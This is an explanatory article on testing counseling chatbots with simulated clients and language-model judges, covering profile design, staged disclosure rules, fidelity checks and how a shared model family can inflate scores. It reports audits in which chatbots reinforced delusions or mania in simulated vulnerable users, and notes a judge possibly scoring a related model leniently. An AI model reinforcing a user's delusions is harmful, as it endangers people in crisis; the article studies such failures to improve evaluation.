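# Testing therapy chatbots with simulated clients, and how a shared model family can inflate the scores

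## What a simulated-client test is, and where one model family can enter it

A simulated-client test evaluates a counseling chatbot without putting it in front of people who need help. Testers instruct a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to play a person seeking counseling. This simulated client exchanges messages with the chatbot under test, called the counselor model. Another language model, the judge, then grades the transcript. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of their own chatbots, and outside groups use them to audit commercial ones.

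Suppose a developer writes a profile for a client named Marta, who is 41, works in a school office and has just missed a promotion. The profile includes her belief that she is not good enough, her assumption that asking for feedback will only let people see this, and her recent habit of avoiding the head teacher. It also describes her as guarded and quick to agree when she wants to end a subject. The developer gives the profile to one language model, with instructions to play Marta, write short messages and avoid neat self-analysis. The counselor model gets only Marta's name, age and reason for coming.

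The two models talk for 15 turns, each made up of one message from the client and one reply. Marta starts by saying that work has been "a bit much lately." The promotion comes up in the fourth turn, and in the seventh she writes that the panel probably saw through her. The counselor model answers warmly and lists three other reasons the panel might have preferred someone else. Marta agrees. They settle on some homework and the session ends.

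The judge now receives the transcript and a rubric of six items, each worth 0 to 6 points. It gives 5 for understanding, 5 for interpersonal effectiveness, 4 for collaboration, 5 for focus and 4 for strategy. Guided discovery gets 3, because the counselor model gave Marta the alternative explanations instead of helping her find them. The session's mean score is 26/6, or about 4.3.

The developer repeats this with 49 more profiles and averages. With N profiles, K rubric items and a score s for each item in each session, the result is

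$$\bar{S}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{ik}$$

If the chatbot scores 4.1 and a rival scores 3.9 on the same profiles, the developer can report a lead of 0.2, but that difference may not matter to a real person in Marta's position.

Published tests are built much like this. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a test from the health company Sword Health, draws each client's demographics, personality and goal from a large pool and has a language model turn them into a four-paragraph life story. The researchers found that without the story, the simulated client often fell back on a few generic biographies. The test keeps its 50 profiles fixed but generates fresh conversations for every chatbot, which makes it harder for a developer to train toward the test. The final score is the average in the formula above, with five rubric items. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley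 and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, instead reports the share of conversations that earned each rating on each of five dimensions, so that a reader can see where a chatbot fails.

### Why developers simulate clients

Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients so that students can practice and examiners can grade them. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses language models instead of actors, for reasons that are still the usual ones. Actors cost money to hire and train. Repeatedly playing a distressed person can distress the actor, and an actor who talks to an untested chatbot may receive harmful replies. An actor's performance also varies from day to day, so two chatbots never meet quite the same client.

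Testing with real clients raises a more serious ethical problem, since a bad reply could reach someone in crisis. Recordings of human sessions are hard to use instead, because privacy rules prevent researchers from getting most of them. Simulation is also cheap. Belli and colleagues estimated that testing one provider's chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026. They recommend a run of 100 profiles, with two conversations per profile and up to 30 turns per conversation.

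Two chatbots tested with the same profile don't meet exactly the same client, because Marta's eighth message depends on the seventh reply, and a language model's output varies even when its input does not. Testers usually repeat the conversations to compensate. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran every pairing of profile and chatbot three times. They measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reruns agree perfectly and near 0 when the differences between reruns are much larger than those between pairings. It was 0.75 for a single run, which leaves a fair amount of noise, and 0.9 for the mean of three.

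Their study also illustrates how people now use these tests. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. The resulting 30 simulated users had 810 conversations with nine general-purpose chatbots, each lasting at most ten turns. The chatbots' concerning behavior was most marked with users vulnerable to psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a minimum estimate of the risk, which seems too confident because they told the simulated users to try to provoke safety failures, and ordinary users may provoke fewer.

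Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a much larger audit in August 2026, with 157 simulated users, 77 model variants and more than 50,000 conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Models released over two years can be compared only because the same profiles were used each time. To make the evaluation more realistic, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce has since released MHUsage, a privacy-preserving dataset on such conversations, which developers of counseling chatbots can also use.

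These audits check whether a chatbot does harm, while a test like Marta's measures how well it counsels. To run such a test, the developer needs a specific type of therapy as the standard and a scale for scoring the chatbot against it.

### The therapies and the instruments

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) works on the links between a situation, what a person thinks in it, and what they then feel and do. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the counselor as guiding the client through structured activities, such as identifying an automatic thought (one that comes unbidden, like Marta's "they saw through me") and examining the evidence for it. This structure suits simulation because a judge can check whether the steps took place.

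Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. The counselor asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that clients voice their own reasons for changing. Lecturing and persuading count as faults. Wang and colleagues used 300 human counseling sessions labeled high or low quality according to the principles of motivational interviewing. A judge using a rubric for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) could rank the same sessions differently without being wrong.

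The Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram is a chart CBT therapists use to show how a client's beliefs, thoughts and reactions are connected. *DiaCBT* (2025), which presents a collection of CBT dialogues, uses six of its parts: core beliefs, intermediate beliefs, situation, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviors. In Marta's profile, "I am not good enough" is the core belief and the rule about feedback is an intermediate belief. A therapist treats the diagram as a working guess and revises it as the client talks, but someone building a simulation can fix it before the first message and use it as the true description of the client.

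The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) is a form that a trained observer uses to rate a therapist's competence in a CBT session. The full scale has eleven items, each rated from 0 to 6, but tests of chatbots often use fewer. In *CCD-CBT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored six items, the same six that Marta's judge used. Chai and colleagues also used language models for their CTRS ratings, and separately asked 20 licensed therapists whether the simulated sessions were plausible.

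On the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people report their own feelings by rating ten positive and ten negative emotions from 1 to 5, so each half totals between 10 and 50. A simulated client has no established feelings to report. Liu and colleagues had a model use the diagram to infer the client's mood before the session and the transcript to predict it afterwards. A gain in positive affect on such a test is therefore a model's estimate of how a fictional person's mood changed.

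### The roles, and who fills them

Marta's session needed three models. A developer who also trains the counselor model can use language models in six roles:

- The profile writer drafts the descriptions of the clients.
- The data writer generates counseling dialogues for training.
- The filter scores those dialogues and throws out the weak ones.
- The base model is the general-purpose model that the developer trains on what is left. The result is the counselor model.
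- The simulated client talks to the counselor model in the test.
- The judge scores the transcript.

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage of data and training, such as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They may also share habits, such as using the same phrases and favoring the same kinds of reply. The table shows which models filled each role in three tests from 2026. For *VERA-MH*, it lists the client and judge models on which the $220 estimate is based.

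| Role | Liu and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Belli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile writer | Diagrams built from a Chinese CBT dataset | Three psychiatrists | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, with a final check by clinicians |
| Data writer | GPT-4o | No such step | No such step |
| Filter | A language model | No such step | No such step |
| Base model or chatbot under test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Nine chatbots, including two Claude and two GPT models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Grok 4 |
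| Simulated client | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o |

The Qwen model was trained on counseling dialogues that GPT-4o wrote, and GPT models then played its client and scored its performance. The base model listed in the first column doesn't reveal this overlap, because Qwen comes from Alibaba and the judge from OpenAI. An evaluation is circular when one model family has shaped both the system and the standard it has to meet. Selecting the training dialogues by the same rubric that the judge later applies can make the evaluation more circular.

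Using two families, as in the last column, spreads the problem more than it removes it. The Claude and GPT chatbots are each tested with a client and scored by a judge from their own family, while no client or judge comes from Gemini's family.

Much of this overlap has an innocent explanation. In *Interactive Agents*, Qiu and Lan (2024) had GPT-4 play both client and counselor in 1,000 dialogues, then trained smaller counselor models on the results. They had first tried four other models, from GPT-3.5 to a large Qwen model, and found that only GPT-4 played the parts in a human-like way. The others wrote too much or ended the session too soon. Even GPT-4's sessions averaged 13 turns, against 40 in the human sessions used for comparison. Developers now have many capable models to choose from, so using one family throughout is mostly a matter of convenience.

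### What a score leaves open

Suppose again that the developer's chatbot scores 4.1 and the rival 3.9. What those scores mean depends partly on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated client behaves like a person. Researchers can study fidelity without scoring the counselor, by comparing simulated clients with human ones. If Marta gives in after one kind word where a person would have held out for half an hour, the test has measured how a chatbot handles easy clients.

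Predictive validity is how well the scores predict results with people. Good fidelity does not guarantee it, because the simulated client could be entirely lifelike while the judge gives high scores for a polished manner that does nothing for anyone's depression. Only data from people who have used the chatbots can show whether the scores are predictive.

Same-family lift is any extra score a system gets because the simulated client or the judge comes from the same model family, after accounting for real differences in quality. A lift of 0.2 would be enough to produce the developer's whole lead. A small lift for one system could occur even in a test with lifelike clients, or in one whose scores broadly track results with people.

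In a test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Claude models played the users and judged the conversations. The safest of the nine chatbots was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a mean score of 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful behavior). They retested it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9, still better than the 3.02 that the runner-up, GPT-5, received in the original test. They conclude that shared family does not explain Claude's first place. They are probably right about the ranking, but the size of the lead is much less certain. Because they changed the user and judge together and retested only the winner, the rise of almost 0.9 could have come from GPT-5 being a stricter judge of every chatbot, GPT-5 being a more provoking user, or the Claude judge having scored a related model leniently.

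## Building the simulated client

The developer first has to set up two separate models, one for Marta and one for the counselor. The developer then has to decide where Marta's history comes from, how cooperative she is, what she may reveal and when, and whether software tracks how the session is going.

### Why one model should not write both sides

A quicker way to produce a counseling session is to give one model Marta's profile and ask it to write the whole dialogue. That model then writes the counselor's lines with access to the profile, so the counselor can steer toward the missed promotion in its second line.

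Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much difference it makes when a model knows both characters' private information. They used 90 social scenarios, such as haggling over a secondhand item or working out whether two strangers have a friend in common, and gave each character a private goal. In the "script" arrangement, one model saw everything and wrote the entire dialogue. In "agents", two models took turns, and each knew only its own character's goal and secrets. "Mindreaders" was the same, except that each model could also see the other's information. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B each produced 450 dialogues per arrangement, and GPT-4 scored how fully the characters achieved their goals.

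The scripts were unrealistically successful. Haggling ended in a sale in 94 percent of them, compared with 30 percent when two separate models negotiated. In the search for a mutual friend, the right name came up on average 13 percent of the way through a script and 39 percent of the way through a dialogue between separate models. The mindreaders found the friend about as well as the scripts did, so the scripts' faster success there comes from knowing both parties' information. The mindreaders did much worse than the scripts at haggling, which suggests that having one model write both parties also pushes them toward agreement. A simulated counseling session is exposed to both problems, since the counselor has to learn about the client and the client may not want to cooperate.

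Training passes this habit on to the model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted dialogues and then had it play one character at a time. After this training, its haggling dialogues ended in a sale 93 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned to be agreeable, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. A counselor model trained on dialogues written by a single author could likewise learn to respond as if clients will eventually agree with it.

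A counselor that has read the client's profile isn't doing the part of the job that the test is supposed to measure. This reason for separating the roles doesn't depend on the size of the gap in 2024. Both models are long out of date, and today's would probably negotiate better under either arrangement. Human raters did, however, find the scripts more natural and the separate models wordy. Testers now usually limit the length of the client's messages.

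Liu and colleagues applied the lesson to therapy when they generated their training dialogues. Their simulated therapist never saw the client's diagram. Instead, a third agent built a working version from the conversation and passed it to the therapist. A language model then compared the working versions with the originals and gave them an average accuracy rating of 2.77 on a scale from 1 (not accurate) to 3 (very accurate). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of good clinical inference, but it could equally mean that the client disclosed almost everything within one session. GPT-4o also played all three parts, so the therapist had the same tendencies as the client even without access to the client's information.

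### Where the profile comes from

Inventing profiles is the cheapest option, raises no privacy problem, and lets a developer decide exactly how many clients of each type to include. Liu and colleagues produced 7,500 diagrams this way. They took a situation and a negative thought from an existing dataset and used GPT-4o to fill in the rest, including the childhood history and the core belief. The weakness is that such clients are a language model's version of troubled people. If models from the same family also play the client and score the session, the client's problems, the client's replies and the scores all come from one family.

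Clinicians can write the profiles instead. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated patient for trainee therapists to practice on. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 new cases inspired by GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of therapy session transcripts. Each case is a Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram with eight parts: the six that *DiaCBT* uses, plus the person's relevant history and coping strategies.

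The diagram is useful because its parts explain one another. The client model can use it to infer how Marta would react if a counselor praised her work, which it couldn't do from a list of symptoms. Since she believes she is not good enough, she may assume the counselor is just being kind. The prompt instructs the model to let the diagram guide its replies without referring to it, because patients don't think in those terms.

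Profiles written by hand can still leave gaps. Of the 106 cases in *Patient-Ψ*, 94 include a belief about being helpless, but none includes "I don't deserve to live," which is on the standard list the psychologists worked from. A developer who used these clients to test a chatbot would need to add others to cover suicidal thinking.

A third source is the published case report. For *CARE-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,500 Chinese counseling cases that practicing counselors had published with their clients' consent. GPT-4o sorted each case under headings such as upbringing, life events, personality, social life and current concerns, and two psychologists checked the results against the original reports. The researchers kept 500 profiles, chosen to cover eight counseling topics and to include at least 150 people at the high and low end of each of five major personality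 traits. The set includes 43 children under 12 and 33 people aged 65 or over, groups that someone inventing profiles could easily leave out.

Real cases contain combinations of problems that nobody would think to make up. But a counselor writes a case report after coming to understand the client, so it probably has more detail on what was wrong than on how the person talked in the first ten minutes.

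In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients from transcripts of sessions in which human smokers had discussed quitting with a chatbot. They used GPT-5.2 to extract a profile from each of 106 transcripts and kept 83 profiles after filtering and manual review. Each profile has four fields: the smoker's background, motivations for change, barriers to change, and next steps the person was willing to consider. Survey answers add details such as how many cigarettes the person smokes a day and how confident they are of quitting.

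The drawback is that a profile can hold only what the smoker told that chatbot, MIBot v6.3A, which is also one of the three counselors Zhu and colleagues later tested. If a smoker had a reason for quitting that MIBot never drew out, no other counselor can draw it out of the simulated version.

Published cases checked by clinicians seem the best starting point for a general test of counseling, because they cover the widest range of problems. Transcripts are better for testing counseling with a narrow purpose, such as helping smokers quit, provided they come from several counselors.

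### Attitude and resistance

Language models play easy clients unless a developer designs them not to. Wang, Milani and colleagues asked 20 mental health practitioners to hold sessions with their simulated patient and with a plain GPT-4 patient given only a general description of depression or anxiety. The practitioners found the plain version too forthcoming, and one said it felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist." GPT-4 rated the plain version as more realistic in the same sessions, so a developer shouldn't rely on a language model to choose the more realistic client.

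The simplest remedy is to give the client a conversational style. Patient-Ψ has six: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to tangents, and eager to please. Psychologists marked which styles suited each case, so that the style fits the client's beliefs. Marta's style mixes reserved and eager to please. A client who agrees with everything can be harder to help than one who argues, because the counselor may not notice that nothing has changed.

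The mix of client attitudes can change how chatbots rank. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated client a positive, neutral or negative attitude toward counseling and compared six chatbots. Their own chatbot raised the client's estimated positive affect by 5.98 points with positive clients and by 2.56 with negative ones. PsyChat raised it by 1.90 points with positive clients, the smallest gain of the six. Its gain with negative clients was about the same, at 1.94, but ranked second because the other four chatbots did much worse than they had with positive clients, in some cases achieving almost nothing. An average over all clients would hide this, so testers should report results separately for each attitude.

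If Marta's attitude is fixed, so that she is guarded whatever the counselor does, a skillful counselor gets no more out of her than a clumsy one. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) therefore treats resistance as a state that arises from the client's beliefs and changes with the counselor's actions. The paper also criticizes simulations that move the client along a predetermined path, because they limit what a counselor can usefully try. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains the client model on conversations with added resistant behavior and has it reason about the client's motives before each reply. This counters a model's tendency to comply more than a prompt does, but it requires training data and a model that the developer can fine-tune.

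*CARE-Bench* uses a more laborious method that works with any model. Ten psychologists chatted with the simulated clients, played by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, and reported what seemed right or wrong. The researchers turned these reports into written principles, with an average of about five per client and a maximum of 22. Under one principle, a client who is disagreeable and closed to new ideas should stubbornly reject suggestions at first and show helplessness only later. Two psychologists had to approve each client.

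Before every reply, the system rewrites the principles as yes-or-no questions, picks the ones that apply at that point in the conversation, and checks a draft against them. If the draft fails, the model revises it until it passes. This is slower than using a single prompt, but it catches drafts in which the simulated client drifts back into being helpful.

The principles, which drew on expert advice about each case, helped somewhat. Two psychology professionals talked to 50 of the clients and rated their authenticity at 5.85 out of 7 with the profile alone and 0.40 higher with the principles. Their rating of whether the client challenged the counselor rose from 3.83 to 4.08, but this was still the lowest of the six qualities they rated, so the clients remained rather easy to counsel.

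### What the client may say, and when

People seldom tell a counselor the most important thing first. A developer can ask the model playing the client to imitate this, as the *Patient-Ψ* prompt does by telling it to reveal deeper concerns gradually. But the model has the whole profile from the first message, and it is likely to bring up everything in its prompt sooner or later.

The alternative is to have software withhold parts of the profile and add them to the client model's prompt only when the counselor has earned them. The client can't leak these facts early because they aren't in its prompt yet. This also gives the tester a record of what the counselor drew out and at which turn.

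Withholding information from the client model has a drawback that its advocates don't discuss much. People's fears affect what they say long before they mention them. If the model doesn't know that Marta dreads being found out, it can't have her hesitate for that reason. A sensible compromise is to let the model see the beliefs that shape the client's manner, but withhold specific facts, reasons and plans.

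Software that releases information in stages also has to keep track of how far the session has progressed. Developers call this tracking the client's internal state. Otherwise, the model has to infer from the transcript how willing the client has become, and it tends to overestimate. But to track the state, the developer has to commit to a theory of how people change. Evoke-Sim, which Zhu and colleagues built from their smokers' profiles, illustrates both the control that tracking gives the developer and the theory it requires.

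### Evoke-Sim step by step

Evoke-Sim tests evoking, the part of motivational interviewing in which the counselor first brings out the client's mixed feelings about a change and then helps strengthen the client's own reasons for it. Practitioners call statements in favor of changing "change talk" and statements in favor of staying the same "sustain talk."

At the start, the client model sees only the smoker's background. The session then has to pass through three stages, in order and without going back:

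1. **Ambivalence.** The client must express at least one motivation for quitting and one barrier against it. If this hasn't happened within 10 client turns, the client ends the session.
2. **Change talk.** The client's statements must swing clearly toward quitting. The system measures this with a change score, which has to reach 3.
3. **Commitment.** The client must commit to quitting after discussing a possible next step. The session has then reached its goal.

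The change score covers the client's ten most recent labeled turns, counted from the beginning of stage 2. It is the number of turns with change talk minus the number with sustain talk:

$$s=\#\text{change talk}-\#\text{sustain talk}$$

Five statements for quitting, two against and three neutral ones would give a score of 5 − 2 = 3, which is enough to move on. The client leaves if the score falls to a floor, set between −3 and −6. The floor is lower for smokers who started out more confident about quitting, more ready to do it and more convinced it was important, so they put up with more before they leave.

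Each turn begins with the counselor's message. One language model classifies what the message asks for, and another classifies how the counselor is behaving. Fixed rules then decide what the client may reveal:

- The client reveals at most one new item per turn, and only if the counselor asked for that kind of item.
- If the counselor asks for three or more kinds at once, the client reveals nothing new.
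- In the first two stages, the client may talk about wishes, abilities, reasons and needs, but refuses to discuss next steps or make a commitment. Three such refusals bring the session to an early end.
- If the counselor confronts the client or pushes advice without permission, the client expresses dismay. In stage 1 the client also refuses to answer, and later on falls back on a reason for continuing to smoke.

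The client model receives the decision and the items released so far, and writes one short sentence. Another model labels that sentence as change talk, sustain talk or neither, and the label updates the score. The rules are ordinary code and always give the same result for the same labels, but a classifier that mistakes a gentle question for a push can still trigger the wrong rule.

### How much the rules changed the results

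Zhu and colleagues compared Evoke-Sim with a profile-only client, which had the full profile and the same basic instructions from the first turn but no disclosure rules. They ran both types of client with each of three counselors on all 83 profiles, for a total of 498 sessions. One counselor, MINA, was instructed to be judgmental and confrontational. MIBot v6.3A was instructed to follow motivational interviewing. MI-Evoke used MIBot's prompt plus a module that picked a counseling strategy for each turn.

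The table gives the share of sessions that ended in commitment and the average final change score. It also gives the share of client turns containing invented facts and a general quality rating from 1 to 5, which GPT-5.2 assigned using a standard scale for motivational interviewing.

| Counselor | Client | Reached commitment | Final change score | General rating | Turns with invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
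| MINA | Profile-only | 89% | 4.7 | 2.19 | 86% |
| MINA | Evoke-Sim | 0% | −2.0 | 1.05 | 46% |
| MIBot v6.3A | Profile-only | 94% | 4.9 | 4.70 | 55% |
| MIBot v6.3A | Evoke-Sim | 23% | −0.9 | 3.81 | 47% |
| MI-Evoke | Profile-only | 100% | 5.1 | 4.44 | 29% |
| MI-Evoke | Evoke-Sim | 99% | 5.1 | 4.37 | 41% |

The first row shows a serious problem with using profile-only clients. MINA, a counselor designed to be bad, bullied 89 percent of them into committing to quit. A developer who looked only at that outcome would have concluded that MINA was nearly as good as MIBot.

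The client's design even changed which of the two better counselors scored higher on the general scale. MIBot led MI-Evoke by 4.70 to 4.44 with profile-only clients but trailed it by 3.81 to 4.37 with Evoke-Sim. The disclosure records help explain why. In its Evoke-Sim sessions, MIBot drew out 90 percent of the clients' barriers but only 32 percent of their motivations, so the clients spent much of the time explaining why they smoked.

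Evoke-Sim also made the clients disclose information more slowly. With MIBot, profile-only clients took about 5 turns to reveal a quarter of their motivations, barriers and next steps, while Evoke-Sim clients took about 17.

Evoke-Sim reduced invented facts for two counselors but increased them for MI-Evoke, from 29 to 41 percent of turns. One reason may be that a client with most of its profile withheld has to make something up when it runs out of material. The measure also puts Evoke-Sim at a disadvantage, since it counts any fact that the client model hasn't yet received as invented. By the same method, the human smokers who originally talked to MIBot had a rate of 7 percent, so both designs still need to improve a lot.

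All three counselors ran on GPT-5.2, as did both types of client, the classifiers and the model that gave the general ratings. This limits the conclusions we can draw about the counselors. The experiment did not test how Evoke-Sim would behave with a counselor from another model family, or with another model playing the smoker.

The second, more damaging limit is that MI-Evoke received the same runtime signals that control the simulated client: the current stage, the change score, and the label the system had just given the client's last message. It also had instructions for reaching the goal of each stage. The signals therefore indicated when the client would start accepting questions about next steps, information that neither a counselor working with a person nor an outside chatbot tested on this client could have. MIBot, which had the same basic prompt without the signals or stage instructions,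 reached commitment in 23 percent of sessions, compared with 99 percent for MI-Evoke. Better counseling may explain some of that gap, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the advantage of seeing the client's control signals.

The comparison between MINA and MIBot is fairer, because neither received the signals. MINA brought out both sides of the client's ambivalence in 49 percent of its Evoke-Sim sessions, and MIBot did so in all of its sessions. The simulation's rules partly determine this result too, because they tell clients to refuse when a counselor confronts them, so a confrontational counselor was bound to do badly. The result confirms that the simulation follows the theory of motivational interviewing, but it doesn't show whether smokers behave as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues say that their scores are not evidence about patients.

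Even so, rules of this kind are a better choice than a profile-only client for most tests of counseling.

### A worked profile and disclosure rule

The same approach works for Marta. The change she is unsure about is asking the interview panel for feedback.

| Part of the profile | Content | When the client model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Background and manner | 41, works in a school office, missed a promotion, avoids the head teacher; guarded, writes short messages, agrees in order to end a subject | From the start |
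| Core belief | "I am not good enough" | From the start, with an instruction never to state it outright |
| Reason for asking | She wants to apply again next year | When the counselor asks what feedback might do for her |
| Reason against asking | She expects the panel to confirm her worst fear | When the counselor asks what makes it difficult |
| Possible next step | Emailing the one panel member she trusts | When the counselor asks what she might do, once she is ready |

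Marta is ready once she has given a reason on each side and her change score has reached 3. If the counselor asks for a plan or a promise before then, the request releases nothing, and the client model is told to put the counselor off. After three such requests, Marta ends the session.

Suppose that by the fifth turn Marta has mentioned little besides the promotion. If the counselor asks, "What makes it hard to ask them for feedback?", the software classifies this as a question about a barrier and gives the client model her reason for not asking. The model uses that reason to write Marta's reply, "They'd only tell me what I already know," which the counselor can then explore.

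If the counselor instead writes, "Can you promise me you'll ask for feedback by Friday?", the software releases nothing and records one refusal. Marta replies, "Yeah, maybe. It's a busy week." A Marta simulated from a profile alone would have the trusted colleague in her prompt and a habit of agreeing, and might well have promised to send the email tomorrow.

A classifier could mistake Marta's evasive "Yeah, maybe" for change talk and raise her score. The developer should therefore exclude replies to premature requests from the change score. Otherwise, a counselor could make Marta ready to change just by pressing her until she agreed.

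## Checking that the simulated client behaves like a human client

Marta now has a history, a guarded manner and rules about what she may reveal, but the developer still needs evidence that she writes what a person in her position would write. The developer can check this at four levels: the single reply, the whole session, the individual profile, and the spread across all the clients in the test. A simulated client can do well at one level and badly at another, so a fidelity score means little unless the reader knows which level it describes.

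### What each level can show

A checker can judge each reply on its own, asking whether a person could plausibly have written it and whether its facts agree with the profile. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of medical AI systems in general practice, two senior physicians did this for every patient message in 32 simulated consultations. This check catches invented facts and phrases no client would use, but it misses problems that only show across several messages. For example, "I'm scared the panel was right about me" is believable from Marta, but not as early as her second message.

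Checking the pace of the whole session involves looking at how soon the client opens up, whether her mood improves suspiciously steadily, and whether she ever pushes back. Clinicians usually judge this by reading transcripts, and in VERA-MH they rated the realism of the simulated users. But a realistic session can still fail to match the client's profile. If Marta spent the session worrying about a medical test that isn't in her profile, a reader who hadn't seen the profile would find nothing wrong.

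Comparing the session with the individual profile would reveal that mistake, but getting the facts right isn't enough. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for testing psychiatric consultations, tried giving a model only the patient's record. The model's statements matched the record reasonably well, but clinicians rated the resulting patients poorly. This level also assumes that the profile is realistic. If it describes an unlikely person, a faithful simulation will be unlikely too.

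The last level compares the whole set of clients with a group of people. This comparison can show that 50 clients are too similar, which can't be seen by checking any one of them, but it can't identify which client is wrong. Errors can also cancel out. If Marta and another client in the set swapped behavior, the averages would not change.

Experts can find a simulated client convincing even when its language differs measurably from that of human clients. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* (Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues, 2025), 16 mental health professionals held sessions with two clients played by GPT-4, one anxious and one depressed. In 14 of the 15 sessions with the anxious client, the professional found its story coherent and convincing. The researchers then compared the types of words the simulated clients used with those used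 by human clients in webchat sessions. The anxious client differed significantly on three of eight features, including how often it mentioned family and negative emotions, and the depressed client differed on four of nine. Some of this may come from having only two characters, since one realistic client might seldom mention her family, though it would be unrealistic if no client in a test did.

### Clients who are too much alike

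People with equally severe depression often have different symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests whether simulated patients do too. Its main instrument is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The study compares only people and simulated patients with the same total score, *t*, and defines diversity as the average difference between the answers of two randomly chosen respondents:

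$$D(t)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|X_k-X'_k\right|$$

Suppose one person scores 3 for each of sleep, energy and appetite, another scores 3 for each of low mood, worthlessness and concentration, and both score 0 on everything else. Both total 9, but their answers differ by 18 points when the differences on each item are added up. Two simulated patients who each score 1 on all nine items also total 9, but their answers are identical.

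The simulated patients' answers were much more uniform than real people's. The researchers told 17 models only how severe the patient's depression was. At total scores from 15 to 24, two real respondents' answer sheets differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two from the same model. On the first eight items, which leave out suicidal thoughts, the models reported every symptom at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 62 percent for people with the same totals.

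In a separate dataset on trauma symptoms, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as students who were really injured. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often as the injured students, so pretending alone doesn't explain why the models exaggerate.

The study attributes the sameness partly to how little the prompt contains. Naming one of four severity levels gives the model at most two bits of information, so any further differences between patients have to come from random variation in its answers. With this one-line prompt, the median diversity across seven models was 16 percent of the human level. Adding a biography raised it only to 23 percent, and telling the model that people with the same severity differ raised it to 29 percent. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words worked better. In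 simulated interviews, this restored half to two thirds of the variation.

Uniform clients can hide a flaw in the system being tested. The researchers compared an interviewing system designed to identify each patient's symptoms with one that always reported every symptom. On patients with real profiles, the first was correct on 96 to 98 percent of symptoms and the second on about 81 percent. On patients given only a severity, the two were indistinguishable. Similarly, a counselor model that treats every unhappy client as a poor sleeper would do fine with 50 clients who all sleep badly.

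Simulated clients can also seem realistic individually but be unrealistic as a population. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) collected 28,800 simulated responses from four inexpensive models, covering 120 combinations of race, gender, income and relationship status. Among the simulated people with elevated depression scores, 97.3 percent satisfied a diagnostic rule a clinician might use to check a single case. But 18.2 percent of all simulated people reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5 percent of American adults.

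A developer shouldn't simply correct for this, because people who seek counseling are not a cross-section of the public. When Keough used a group of severely ill people entering treatment as the standard, the error was in the opposite direction. The developer has to decide which population the simulated clients represent before checking how many are severely depressed. About a third of the simulated people also changed severity category when the same model answered the same prompt twice, so if Marta's profile leaves her symptoms vague, their severity may vary from run to run.

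### PSI-Bench: comparing sessions with human conversations

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated clients with depression to 1,398 human conversations. These included 167 motivational interviewing transcripts, 308 counseling transcripts, and 923 chats in which paid online workers sought and gave emotional support. The conversations were acted or crowdsourced, not recordings of actual therapy.

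They built a simulated client from the profile of each person in these conversations and had it talk to a counselor played by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, for up to 16 turns. They compared the two sets of conversations on five measures:

- **Therapeutic stage.** A model labels each client message as stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect, showing change, or filler.
- **Emotional tone.** The same model labels each message as positive, negative or neutral.
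- **Vocabulary.** A formula measures how varied the client's words are over a whole conversation.
- **Length.** This covers words per message and words per sentence.
- **Signs of depression in the language.** These are absolute words such as "always," gloomy words, and hesitations such as "um."

For stage and tone, the score depends on how the whole group moves through the session. At each turn *i*, the researchers compare the share of simulated clients in each category, $\psi_i$, with the share of human clients, $r_i$. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, average it over the 16 turns and subtract the result from 100:

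$$\text{score}=100-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathrm{JSD}(\psi_i\,\|\,r_i)$$

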